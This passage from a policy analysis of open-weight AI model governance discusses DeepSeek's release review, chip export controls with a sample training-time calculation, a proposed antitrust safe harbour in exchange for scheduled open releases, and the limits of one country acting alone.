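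DeepSeek's L2 threshold would also rise if a rival published a strong model without testing it, which is likely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies in October 2026 and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them.

The committee that approves releases would have at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, legal, safety, product and other teams. It could invite outside experts but wouldn't have to. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. For DeepSeek, withholding a model's weights for safety might also be profitable, because it would assess its paid service separately and could still sell access to the model. Customers who needed their own copy would have to go to another company, such as Moonshot.

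### Chips and exports

Governments can restrict exports of the weights or of the chips needed to train and run a model. American export rules have generally exempted already public information, including most published weights. The June order on Claude Fable 5 could take effect within hours because it applied to a closed model on Anthropic's servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

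Chips are one such point, since few companies make the best ones. Suppose a Chinese developer has a cluster that performs 2.5 × 10^18 useful operations per second, an invented figure. Training a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the largest Chinese amount so far, would take:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 2.5 × 10^18 = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

With half as many chips, training would take about 185 days instead of 93, so the control would delay the model by three months. The developer might instead spend the same 93 days on a model with half as much training. That could affect the lag similarly, but only until the developer found more efficient methods or bought other chips.

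Chip controls apply to a handful of manufacturers and cloud companies, so they are easier to enforce than a rule for everyone with a copy of a model. But a chip that trains a hacking model in Beijing could also run a translation service in Jakarta, so restricting it makes it harder for the Indonesian user to leave a closed provider. The controls would barely affect models that fit on a gaming card. Enforcement has also been uneven. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. They also report a push in Congress for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

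### An antitrust exemption in return for weights

The Manhattan Institute wants to increase the supply of American open models, whereas the proposals above all try to limit something. The leading American labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate on security threats and against distillation without being sued for collusion. The institute proposes granting it to labs that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

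This would help with the main weakness in users' ability to leave closed providers, which is that they have no claim on the next open model. A ministry or hospital could plan around known release dates instead of hoping that Meta or Alibaba will publish again. But it would also need licences that let it use the models freely. The institute found that, among open models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases but only 29% of American ones came with one of two standard permissive licences.

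The releases would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and unlikely to reveal the labs' secrets. The institute believes some models meet all three conditions but admits that the range may be narrow. Raschka's figures show that it is. A lab that published its flagship models six months after launch would offer customers about as much as Amazon's Ergo already does. To beat K3.1 Pro, it would have to publish within three months, while it was still earning money from the model. The range would widen if Chinese developers kept more of their best models closed.

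The bargain would be voluntary, and a lab would accept it only if cooperation were worth more than the sales it lost. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model that was due for release. A dangerous model, once released, would stay public even if Congress took back the exemption. The exemption might also tempt labs to coordinate on prices, so it would have to cover only security matters.

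Congress is also considering a less demanding bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Uren likewise thinks the United States should build up its own open models instead of only obstructing China's, because American companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese ones.

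### When one country acts alone

A country can protect its own offices and power grid, and add to the world's supply of open models, without anyone's help. But to keep a dangerous ability from the world, it needs other countries to cooperate, because their developers may publish it.

| Rule | What one country can do alone | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Keep chosen models out of its own networks | Attackers and hosts abroad |
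| Mandatory tests | Check its own developers and foreign ones that want its customers | Developers who publish elsewhere |
| Tiered release | Restrict models its own companies make | Similar models from other countries |
| Chip controls | Slow other countries' training, if it controls the supply | Chips already sold, and small models |
| Scheduled open releases | Give users everywhere another supplier | Foreign labs, and domestic ones that decline |

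The effect of a publication rule depends on how far the country's open models lead everyone else's. By Raschka's figures, an American rule that withheld Ergo would not have kept any new general ability from the public in December, because K3.1 Pro was already stronger. If a Chinese rule had withheld China's strongest models, Ergo would have been the best open model, and the gap between open models and the closed frontier would have been 177 days instead of 93, a delay of 84 days. Hacking and biology abilities matter most, but they may not follow the general index, so the delay for them could be quite different.

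If the United States and China both withheld models above the same threshold, the next supplier would probably be Mistral, which the Centre for Future Generations puts 6 to 12 months behind the best systems. K3.1 Pro is about three months behind, so the rule would add roughly three to nine months of delay. Companies could fix a lot of software in that time. Preparing for an engineered virus might take years, so a rule aimed at biology would need more countries to join, including any whose developers caught up in the meantime.
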